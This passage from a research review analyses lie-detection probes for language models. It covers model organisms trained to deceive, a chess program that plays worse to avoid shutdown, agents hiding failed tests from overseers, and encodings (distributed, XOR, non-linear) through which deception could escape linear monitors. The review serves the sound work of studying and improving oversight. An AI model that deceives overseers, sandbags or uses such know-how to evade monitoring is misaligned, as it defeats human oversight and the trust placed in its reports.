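The two groups also define lying differently. Kretschmar and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model holds the opposite belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues count it only if the model holds that belief in the context where it makes the statement. Under their definition, Gemini's claim to be Qwen would not be a lie if the prompt had really changed Gemini's belief.

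In another setting, Harm Pressure, the model answers multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics, and the prompt makes the possible harm explicit. In an early version, the user says that a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Gemma probably wasn't trying to fool the user, although it may have been trying to and failed to suppress the explanation.

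Cooney and colleagues had an AI model trained to be helpful without safety refusals check the answer key for one model's samples, those from Llama 3.3 70B. The checker's answers differed from the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A lie depends on what Llama believed, so a label can be right even when the key is wrong. But if Llama's answer matched a wrong key, it may have been guessing, and a different guess under pressure would look like a lie. Even if none of the disputed lies were real, a perfect detector would still score 0.83, so bad labels alone can't explain near-chance results in this setting.

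### False confessions from Llama 3.3 70B

Many of the surveyed organisms are based on Llama 3.3 70B, the model Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied. Cooney and colleagues found that the unmodified model often confesses to aims that nobody trained it to have:

| Questions about | False confessions |
|---|---|
| Hidden objectives and exploiting reward models | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Deliberate underperformance | 3 of 11 (27%) |
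| Four AuditBench behaviours, 40 questions each | 7 or 8 of 40 for each behaviour (17.5–20%) |

The paper counts four false confessions in the first set but describes five. The model said that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective", so its answers partly depended on wording. Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models made no false confessions in the second set, and two Qwen models made at most one per behaviour in the third. The samples are small, but they suggest that Llama 3.3 70B is unusually bad at describing itself.

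When a test asks a Llama-based organism about its hidden aim, a denial may be a lie, or the model may not know what it was trained to do. Cooney and colleagues questioned a version trained to exploit the biases of reward models. In the answers they list, it denied this aim eight times, admitted to it three times, and falsely claimed to want to take over the world. If the model doesn't know its aim, a detector is right not to flag its denials.

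### Why proving a belief favours detectable lies

Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can use a lie as a test case only if some method already reveals the belief behind it, so their tests leave out lies that no method can reveal.

Suppose 100 coding agents lie about a failed test, and researchers keep only the 60 that mention the failure in their chain of thought. If a probe catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40, its measured catch rate is 90% and its true rate is 64%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much this selection inflates the catch rate. Cooney and colleagues ask whether making a belief easier for one method to detect also makes it easier for others to detect.

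Labels taken from the chain of thought can also hide a probe's failures. Smith and colleagues note that if researchers label a response honest whenever the chain of thought contains no deceptive reasoning, they will mislabel every deception that the model didn't reason about in writing. A probe that only detected written reasoning about deception could then score perfectly.

Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for evidence of the belief outside the answers they are testing. The French translation task does this, because the model's translations show what it assumes about the user without researchers having to ask. But a model that also hides its belief in translations would fail the check, and researchers would exclude it.

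### Which results this weakens

Near-chance scores on the earlier model organisms are weak evidence that probes can't read deceptive intent, because the models may not have held the beliefs they denied. Wang and colleagues' failure to detect lies in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Haiku organism trained to exploit reward models has some of the strongest evidence of belief in the literature, because it also exploited biases left out of its training. Missing beliefs also probably don't explain the probes' failures on the Institute's own organisms, since those models reason openly about what they deny. Their denials could still be reflexes rather than deliberate deception.

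High scores on prompted lying are weaker evidence that probes can read deceptive intent, because a probe may be detecting the instruction to lie or the role the model is playing. The same problem applies to the finding that detection improves with capability. If more capable models represent their role more clearly, scores would rise even if real intent became no easier to read.

These tests are also limited by the kinds of lie they contain. EleutherAI, a research organisation, reviewed a lie-detection contest and found that, whether models had been prompted or trained to lie, their lies were often factual claims that could be checked without understanding goals or intent.

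Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic deception, not that these detectors will fail. They see more promise in studying agents that exploit loopholes in complex tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. However, they expect much of this behaviour to be reflexive too.

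## Deception spread over many directions

A model that intends to deceive might still get past a linear probe if traces of its intent are scattered across its activations. Researchers often call such a signal "spread" or "distributed", but these terms can mean three different things, some much harder for a probe to handle than others.

The signal for deception may be spread over many neurons. If lying raises each of a thousand neurons by a tiny amount, no single neuron is enough to detect it. But a linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the neurons, so it can combine the tiny changes into a large one. Most directions are mixtures of many neurons, and this kind of spread doesn't stop a probe from detecting deception.

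Models may also represent different kinds of deception along different directions. A coding agent that hides a failed test and an assistant that falsely compliments a user might have little in common internally. A probe trained on false compliments would then miss the coding agent's deception.

Finally, the signal may be spread across components, layers or tokens. Spread across components matters least, because a probe reads the residual stream, which already combines their outputs, whereas each layer and token has its own activations. Most probes read one layer and average over the tokens of an answer, which dilutes a lie that takes up one sentence of a long report. Suppose a signal of strength 1 is present in only 5 of 100 tokens, and each token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.16, as in the earlier interference calculation. The signal would be 3.2 standard deviations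 above the noise when averaged over all 100 tokens, and 14 when averaged over only those five.

### Twenty-five weak signals

In that calculation, a feature of strength 1 stood 6.4 standard deviations above the noise from 100 other features in 4,096 dimensions. If the model divides the same signal equally over 25 perpendicular directions, each carries 0.2, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. A probe that reads only one of them gets a signal 1.3 standard deviations above the noise. A probe can also use the single direction midway between the 25, which gives each a weight of 0.2. It then reads 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1 against the same noise, so the signal is again 6.4 standard deviations above it.

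Those weights are hard to learn from examples. Suppose they are the difference between the average of n deceptive examples and the average of n honest ones. If each example has its own random set of 100 interfering features, a new deceptive response will score 6.4/√(1 + 200/n) standard deviations above the noise.

| Honest and deceptive examples, each | Signal in a new response, in standard deviations |
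|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |

If all 25 parts of the signal rise together in every lie, the figures are the same as they would be for a signal along one direction, because any fixed combination of directions is itself a direction.

More training examples may not help a probe detect deception that is spread over many directions. Suppose deception uses 25 directions, and each of five kinds uses a separate five. A probe trained on only one kind would miss the other four, however many examples it has, because those examples contain no information about the other 20 directions.

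### One direction or many in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, published in May 2026, looked for both problems in four Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the main test, the models answered factual questions after being told either to be honest or to give a deliberately false answer. A logistic regression probe read the residual stream at the last token of each answer. At the best layer, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model size.

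The study nevertheless "decisively" rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. Its evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. These are the scores of probes that could use only the top few components:

| Components available | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
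|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The table shows only that lying was not the largest source of variation, which doesn't support the conclusion. The first component is the direction along which activations vary most, and that variation could easily come from the subject of the question or the length of the answer. If the subject moves activations by 10 units and lying moves them by 1, the first component will follow the subject, even if a different direction separates lies from honest answers perfectly. The full probe, which scored at least 0.998, is itself one direction. So is a probe that uses five components, because a weighted sum of five directions is a single direction.

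The study also looked for structure in the differences between paired honest and deceptive activations. It compared the variation along each component with the variation after randomly flipping the signs of some differences, and no component stood out at either of the two sizes examined in detail. The paper concludes that deception consists of many weak features and not a coherent subspace. But flipping a vector's sign doesn't change how far it extends along any line, so the spread around zero stays the same. If the analysis subtracts the average difference first, a strong shared direction makes the real data look even less structured than the flipped data. If the study flipped whole difference vectors, as its description suggests, the test would almost certainly have given this result however the models stored deception.

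### Lies that failed and answers in pirate style

The probe's high scores on the main test may have little to do with lying. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probe detected these failed lies about as well as successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively in the 27B model, and 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4B model.

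The probe was therefore detecting that the model had been told to deceive, or perhaps an intention that it didn't carry out. In all four models, AUROC also exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which may partly reflect the system prompt, according to the study. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers scored between 0.48 and 0.56, so the probe wasn't simply picking up vocabulary. A probe that detects only instructions would miss an agent that decided to lie by itself.

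Adding a style instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", made the probes much worse. The study tried eight styles:

| Model | AUROC without a style | Mean AUROC over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

The near-perfect scores reported earlier for the 4B and 27B models came from new probes, which the researcher trained on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested on the other four. The paper concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse and that style and deception are no more entangled in larger models than in small ones.

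For the 27B model, however, the first experiment, in which the probe's performance collapsed, used layer 27, while the second, in which it recovered, used layer 34. A probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.921 on the four held-out styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Training on varied styles added only 0.062. The 4B model's plain probe also did much better in the second experiment, averaging 0.91 over the eight styles instead of 0.76, although the paper reports a change of layer only for the 27B model.

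The conclusion that the signal survives in large models still holds, and is arguably stronger, since a plain probe found most of the signal. But the choice of layer mattered more than the training data, and the plain test would not have guided that choice, because every layer of every model beyond the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996 on plain answers. The signal may be robust in only a few layers even when it seems to be available everywhere, and an overseer would need varied test data to find those layers.

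### Whether kinds of deception move apart with size

The same study trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on another. It used instructed lies, role-play that calls for deception, and answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. The last two rows below are calculated from the published scores.

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
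| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Mean distance from 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

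*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* concludes that kinds of deception become increasingly disjoint as models grow. This claim rests mainly on the 27B model, because the probes' mean score on new kinds of deception rises slightly from 1B to 12B. "Disjoint" is also the wrong word for the 27B result. A probe whose direction is unrelated to the new kind of deception should score about 0.5. A score of 0.15 means the probe ranks cases backwards, and reversing its sign would give 0.85. Distance from 0.5 is therefore a better measure of how much two kinds share, and it shows no steady trend with model size.

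A reversed probe doesn't help an overseer, who can't tell that the sign is wrong without labelled examples of the new kind. But the reversal suggests that the two datasets share some feature, such as agreeing with the user, that accompanies deception in one and honesty in the other.

The study also checked whether the poor transfer came from reading the wrong layer, and found that it didn't. That check was meant to start by repeating the transfer scores at the original layers, but its means were 0.711 for the 12B model and 0.602 for the 27B model, compared with 0.575 and 0.418 in the main results. The finding is hard to rely on until someone explains this mismatch. The results also come from one family of models, whereas Cooney and colleagues found across 31 models that prompted lies became easier to detect as models became more capable.

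### A general direction behind poor transfer

Two datasets may share a direction even if a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other, because the probe may have missed that direction.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five types of true and false statements (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other types. But they did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes a correct answer to match that of a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each of them, about as well as the best specialised probe.

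To see what the probes had in common, the researchers found a direction that worked on all the datasets, removed it from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They could repeat this several times. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the rest. They conclude that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, and that earlier researchers disagreed because their probes picked up different mixtures of these directions.

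Their measure of similarity, a cosine weighted by how much activations vary, also helps explain why two probes can point in unrelated directions and still give similar scores. The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions alike, but activations barely vary along most of them. For example, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but they give almost identical scores if activations vary a hundred times more along the first dimension than the second. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the differences in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained only 56%.

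The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a shared concept than it appears. If five kinds of deception had five perpendicular directions, a probe could detect every kind to some extent by adding the directions together, even if the model had no general concept of deception. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because pushing Llama 3.1 8B along most of the specific directions made it slightly favour correct answers, while pushing it along the general direction had the opposite effect. Some of the poor transfer may also have other causes. For example, a model that defers to someone who claims to be a mathematician may have changed its mind rather than lied.

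Only a test on a kind of deception left out of its training can show whether a joint probe is useful. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between subjects such as geography and science in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but all the lies used the same template, so the probe may have learned the template instead of deception.

*The Geometry of Lies* ran a harder test using Liars' Bench. Its detectors included a "persona" direction, the difference between a model's average activations when playing deceptive and honest characters. On Llama 3.3 70B, this direction and a probe trained on all the other datasets each averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on unseen lies, with one dataset excluded.

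In that dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, and the persona direction mostly tracked the wording of the denial. The researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer", and on Llama the direction separated them no better than random directions might. They built a "knowledge" direction by putting the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. Detecting lies about knowledge seems to require a direction that general training on deception doesn't supply.

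### Finding the components that carry over

If the useful signal lies in a small part of activation space, discarding the rest could stop a probe from learning irrelevant cues. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested them on three other datasets. In two, the model played a stock trader that had used inside information and either reported on its trades or answered a direct question about them. In the third, it deliberately underperformed.

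They kept the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Probes trained on the test datasets could separate honest from deceptive responses well using only these components, with AUROCs from 0.869 to 0.950. The researchers then searched for the subset of components that worked best when the probe's weights still came from role-play:

| Components used | Trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
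|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best subset, chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The best subsets contained only 8 to 15 components on average. The original probe relied most on other components, so it had mainly used features that worked for role-play and little else. The best subsets' performance is an upper limit, though, because finding them required labelled examples from the test datasets.

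The middle row needs no such labels. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the role-play examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap on trading reports but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. (On the direct question about trades, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve.)

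The descriptions suggest why the method might fail on a real plan. Two of the components that helped on both harder tests contrasted denial or deflection with specific details. GPT-5-mini's output included the caveat that honest people also deny things and liars can invent elaborate detail. A probe built on such components might score a coding agent as honest if the agent hid a failed test behind pages of accurate statistics.

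### Deception without an instruction

Overseers would most like to detect deception that happens without an instruction to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without such an instruction in Llama 3.1 70B. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard injured a worker, and the prompt says that reporting it would bring heavy fines. When a user asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury, the model sometimes invented a false answer or left out the important facts, although nobody had told it to.

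Averaged over the tokens of the response, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Probes trained on one case partly worked on the other:

| Trained on → tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.934 |
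| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.893 |

The bottom row is the case an overseer would face, and the score is encouraging, but it depended heavily on the layer used. Luikham obtained this score by training the probe at the last token of the prompt and applying it to the tokens of the response, at layer 35. With one random seed, the same method scored 0.87 at layer 35, 0.64 at layer 30 and 0.50 at layer 25. Without examples of spontaneous deception, an overseer could not have known which layer to use. When a probe trained on instructed examples was also used to classify the type of deception, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

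Token position mattered just as much for probes trained on spontaneous deception. They scored 0.934 on the response but 0.530 at the last token of the prompt, barely above chance.

Interventions provide better evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception share something. In scenarios where the model fabricated an answer without being told to, pushing its activations away from the direction found in instructed deception made 97% of the answers honest. Using the direction from spontaneous examples made 86% honest, and using random directions made 35% honest. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 scenarios, but the gap from random directions is large.

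Hollinsworth and colleagues got less encouraging results in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their detector ranked spontaneous deception much less reliably than instructed deception, and a version trained on text from other sources may have done no better than chance. Their sample of spontaneous cases was small.

Spontaneous deception is closer than lying on request to the behaviour that overseers fear. But Luikham's prompts spelled out the motive, and another language model labelled the answers based on their text. Misleading a user to spare an employer a fine also differs from plotting against overseers, and nobody has measured how similar the two are inside the model.

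### Several specialised probes or one general probe

If different kinds of deception use different directions, an overseer could train a probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues argue for this approach. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including exaggeration, concealment and forged evidence, and trained a probe for Gemma 2 9B on each pair. They also tried 34 broader ways of telling a model to be honest or dishonest.

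Replacing the standard probe with the best single alternative, chosen using a small set of labelled examples from three of the ten datasets, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797. The gain was largest on questions that pressure a model to lie about facts it knows, where a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

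Choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, so the researchers made two checks. First, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Second, they generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12.

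Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably. The named kinds also match the model's own categories poorly. The 16 probes fell into four groups with similar scores, and one group combined evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. Even the best specialised probes performed far worse than the near-perfect probes trained directly on each dataset.

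An overseer watching for plans against them can't know the kind in advance. The example of five kinds of deception with perpendicular directions shows what is at stake. Five specialised probes read their own kinds at full strength, but each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false alarm rate at 1%. The best general probe lies midway between the five directions and reads each kind at only 1/√5, or 0.45, of its strength. With the same noise as before, this is how often each approach would catch a deceptive response:

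| Deceptive response | Five specialised probes | One general probe |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five known kinds | over 99% | 70% |
| New kind, cosine of 0.6 with one known kind | 83% | 27% |
| New kind, cosine of 0.2 with all five | 25% | 70% |
| New kind, unrelated to any of them | 1% | 1% |

Specialised probes work better if the new deception closely resembles a kind already seen, and a general probe works better if it slightly resembles every kind seen so far. The evidence so far doesn't show which is more likely for a plan against overseers. Luikham's cosines of about 0.5 suggest that instructed and spontaneous deception are fairly closely related, but the denials of knowledge in *The Geometry of Lies* look more like the bottom row.

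Overseers could run both, but each would need a stricter threshold. They could also estimate how well a set of detectors would catch unfamiliar kinds of deception by leaving out one kind at a time, both in training and when choosing the layer and threshold. Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuned detectors that answer in words lose much of their accuracy in such tests. Probes have a similar problem at the low false alarm rates that monitoring requires. *The Geometry of Lies* tested six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

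## Encodings that a linear probe cannot read

Even with unlimited training data, a linear probe fails if no direction separates lies from honest statements. This can happen when a model stores both what it believes and what it says but never compares the two.

Suppose a coding agent reports the result of a test run. Let b be +1 if the agent believes the tests passed and −1 if it believes they failed. Let s be +1 if it says they passed and −1 if it says they failed. The agent lies when b and s differ, so that b·s = −1. If its activations store b and s along one direction each, and nothing else that bears on lying, any linear score has the form

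score = βb + γs + c

where β, γ and c depend on the probe's weights. There are four cases:

| The agent believes the tests | It says they | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | passed | honest | c + β + γ |
| failed | failed | honest | c − β − γ |
| failed | passed | lie | c − β + γ |
| passed | failed | lie | c + β − γ |

The two honest scores average c, and so do the two lying scores. A threshold with both lying scores above it and both honest scores below it would require the lying scores to have a higher average, so no such threshold exists for any choice of weights.

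A linear probe can still get three of the four cases right. The score s − b is 2 when the agent falsely reports a pass, 0 when it is honest, and −2 when it falsely reports a failure, perhaps to get more time for the task. A threshold of 1 catches the false passes without any false alarms. If the four cases are equally common, this threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. But the score's AUROC is only 0.5, because the false failures rank below every honest report.

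A test set could easily hide this problem. If the agent says "passed" in every example, only b varies, and a probe that reads b alone separates lies from honest reports perfectly. On reports of failure, the same probe flags the honest ones and clears the false ones. This might be one reason some of the Gemma 3 probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* scored far below 0.5 on a new kind of deception, although other shared features could have had the same effect. A fair test needs all four combinations of belief and statement.

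### When a model would store the mismatch

Lying becomes linearly readable if the model computes the mismatch between b and s and stores it along a third direction. Two neurons can compute it once b and s are available at the same token, because ReLU(s − b) + ReLU(b − s) is 2 for a lie and 0 for an honest report. Linear readability therefore depends largely on whether the mismatch is useful to the model.

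Models seem to make a similar comparison when they read. The truth of "The city of Beijing is not in China" depends on both where Beijing is and the word "not". Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for plain and negated city statements aligned only in later layers, as if the model had by then combined the fact with the negation.

Any claim about how far this extends to a model's own lies is an inference rather than an experimental result. A model may be able to keep its story consistent without comparing what it said with what it knows. The coding agent could keep "the tests failed" and "I said they passed" as separate records, using the first to fix the code and the second to answer its overseer. It needs to compare them only when its next step depends on whether they differ, such as when deciding whether to leave a line of the log out of its summary.

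Asking "did you lie?" may force the model to make the comparison, because a truthful answer depends on this mismatch. That could be why Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe detected prompted denials about a user's gender that the Apollo probe missed. But a model that always denies lying can answer "no" without comparing anything.

When a model is prompted to lie, a probe can detect this from the model's record of the instruction to deceive, without reading any mismatch between what the model believes and what it says. A model trained to lie by reflex may contain neither the instruction nor the mismatch. A model with a real plan against its overseers might first decide to mislead them and then choose its statements to fit, and a probe could look for a record of that decision. But there may be no such record if the model chooses each statement for a separate reason, such as "say the tests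 passed, because that avoids an inspection".

### XORs with no obvious use

The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. A lie in the example above is the XOR of "believes the tests passed" and "says the tests passed". Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested in an online discussion that language models often store XORs linearly even when they have no obvious reason to. Marks (2024) tried to refute this claim in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* but concluded that it was correct.

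Marks gave Llama 2 13B statements such as "The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico", putting "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe at layer 14 could identify almost perfectly whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" was true (their XOR), although the model has no evident use for this information. He got the same result with random text ending in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

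He then shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still tell Alice from Bob, but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by getting three of the four combinations right. Reading the XOR therefore seems to depend on something the model learned, not just on its thousands of dimensions.

Replies to the post suggest the effect isn't universal. One commenter combined the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. Another reported that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training.

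Commenters also offered explanations. A model may compute each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both. If the coding agent's record of the failed test is consistently a little different when it says the tests passed, a probe can pick up the difference. Or the model may compute some other combination for its own purposes. With features scored 0 or 1,

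a XOR b = a + b − 2 × (a AND b)

so a model that stores "both are true" along its own direction also makes the XOR linearly readable.

No model can make every XOR of its features linearly readable. One commenter proved that doing so for n features, including XORs of three or more, takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is too few for all the XORs of 25 features but more than enough for the 300 XORs that combine only two of them.

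These results are encouraging for lie detection because activations might contain a trace of the mismatch even if the model never uses it, but the trace could be faint. In Marks's data, the names and the word "not" showed up in the first three principal components, while their XOR showed up only from the sixth onwards.

XORs can also make a probe fail on tasks it wasn't trained on. Suppose researchers train a lie detector only on trivia. In that data, "lying" and "exactly one of lying and writing code" always have the same value, so the probe learns to use both. When the model writes code, the two always have opposite values. If the activations store lying with strength 1 and the XOR with strength r, along perpendicular directions, a probe built from the difference between the average lying and honest activations has a signal of 1 + r² on trivia and 1 − r² on code. With r = 0.3, the signal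 falls only from 1.09 to 0.91, but with r = 1 it falls to zero.

Marks points out that if XORs were as strong as ordinary features, linear probes should fail after almost any change of subject. In practice, probes often transfer fairly well, and his truth probe worked on Bob's statements after training only on Alice's. Shah argues that we would expect this if XORs are usually weaker than the features they combine. When an XOR is at least as strong as those features, adding more trivia to the training data won't help, because the probe can learn to ignore the XOR only from data that includes code.

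### Circles and onions

A feature can also take a shape other than a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension and don't break down into simpler ones. They grouped sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and examined the shape each group formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months.

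To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the model's activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 right, so having them doesn't guarantee that a model can use them for a given task.

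Engels and colleagues consider these features linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a plane that two linear readings can locate. A single probe with one cut-off can only divide a circle into two arcs. It can pick out Monday, or Saturday and Sunday, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. If a model arranged its possible attitudes to an overseer in a circle, such a probe could separate the deceptive ones from the rest only if they were next to each other.

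*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoding that is harder to read. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks to memorise up to nine random tokens and repeat them. This older kind of network reads one token at a time and has to fit the whole sequence into a single list of numbers.

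The smallest networks stored every token in the same directions but at a different scale for each position, much as 3.52 stores three digits in one number. To read the last digit, you first have to identify and subtract the digits before it. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum. The researchers call these "onion" representations because they have to be read one layer at a time.

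They tested each possible code by using it to replace tokens in the network's memory. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended sequence:

| Numbers in the network's memory | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
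| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network tends to use separate linear subspaces when it is large enough for the task. This is a rare case where a larger network clearly uses a more linear code, but the task stayed the same size while the networks grew. A more capable language model also has more information to represent.

Transformers could in principle use an onion code too. Normalisation rescales all the layers of the onion by the same factor, so it wouldn't erase the code. But transformers have less need to compress a sequence this way, since attention gives them access to earlier tokens.

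Lee and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, list the features that researchers have found in forms other than a single direction:

| Form | Feature | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Onion | Token position | Gated recurrent networks |
| Circle | Days and months | GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Spiral | The periodic table | Llama 3 70B |
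| Closeness to a central point | Handwritten digits | DINOv2, an image model |
| Closeness to a central point | The word "an" | GPT-2 Large |

None of these features relates to lying, and most have a natural order or cycle, which honesty lacks. In the transformers on the list, the non-linear forms turned up most often in the last layer, while deception probes usually read the middle ones. That is mildly reassuring, but a study that uses only linear tools won't find a non-linear code. Lee and colleagues note that researchers who haven't tried non-linear methods can't rule out that such methods would work better.

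### Whether non-linearity explains the failures so far

Fine-tuned lie detectors offer an indirect test of whether linearity is the main problem with linear probes. If it is, these detectors should transfer much better, because they aren't limited to a weighted sum. When Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to classify whether an answer was a lie, for example, the whole network processed the conversation before producing the classification.

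The study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, used lies that the models produced themselves instead of text written by others. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess program learns that it will be shut down if it plays too well, and picks a worse move. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. The model then chooses a wrong answer marked with a star and justifies its choice without mentioning the star.

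To label the examples, the researchers asked the model each question twice, first neutrally and then under pressure. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with full information about the correct answers, and about a quarter of the labels changed. For cases where a model favours answers presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable. The researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

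They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples, half of them lies, to give a one-token verdict. The AUROC fell from 0.95 on familiar types of lie to about 0.70–0.75 on unfamiliar ones, barely better than asking the original model. Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the first 400 examples, and including more types of lie in the training data didn't improve transfer.

When detectors transferred, the lies were similar on the surface. A detector trained on false claims of inability to do a task with text characters also worked on the chess program, which was hiding its ability too. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

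Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations. The first is that the model may lack information about why it gave its answer. In the star setting, one process may choose the answer and another may write the justification. If the second process has no information about the star, the model isn't hiding anything, and training can't teach it to report information it lacks. Smith and colleagues had already raised the other two. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, and playing a role may change what the model believes, so that the detector learns to recognise the role.

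In each case, a detector could score well on familiar lies by learning to recognize the setting. All three explanations concern whether the model knows it is lying, and they apply whether or not it stores the lie linearly.

The poor transfer is therefore some evidence that linearity isn't the main obstacle. Two other results suggest the same. Natarajan and colleagues' linear probes were nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same kind of deception, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found almost no gain from non-linear probes on Gemma 3, although the linear ones had almost no room to improve.

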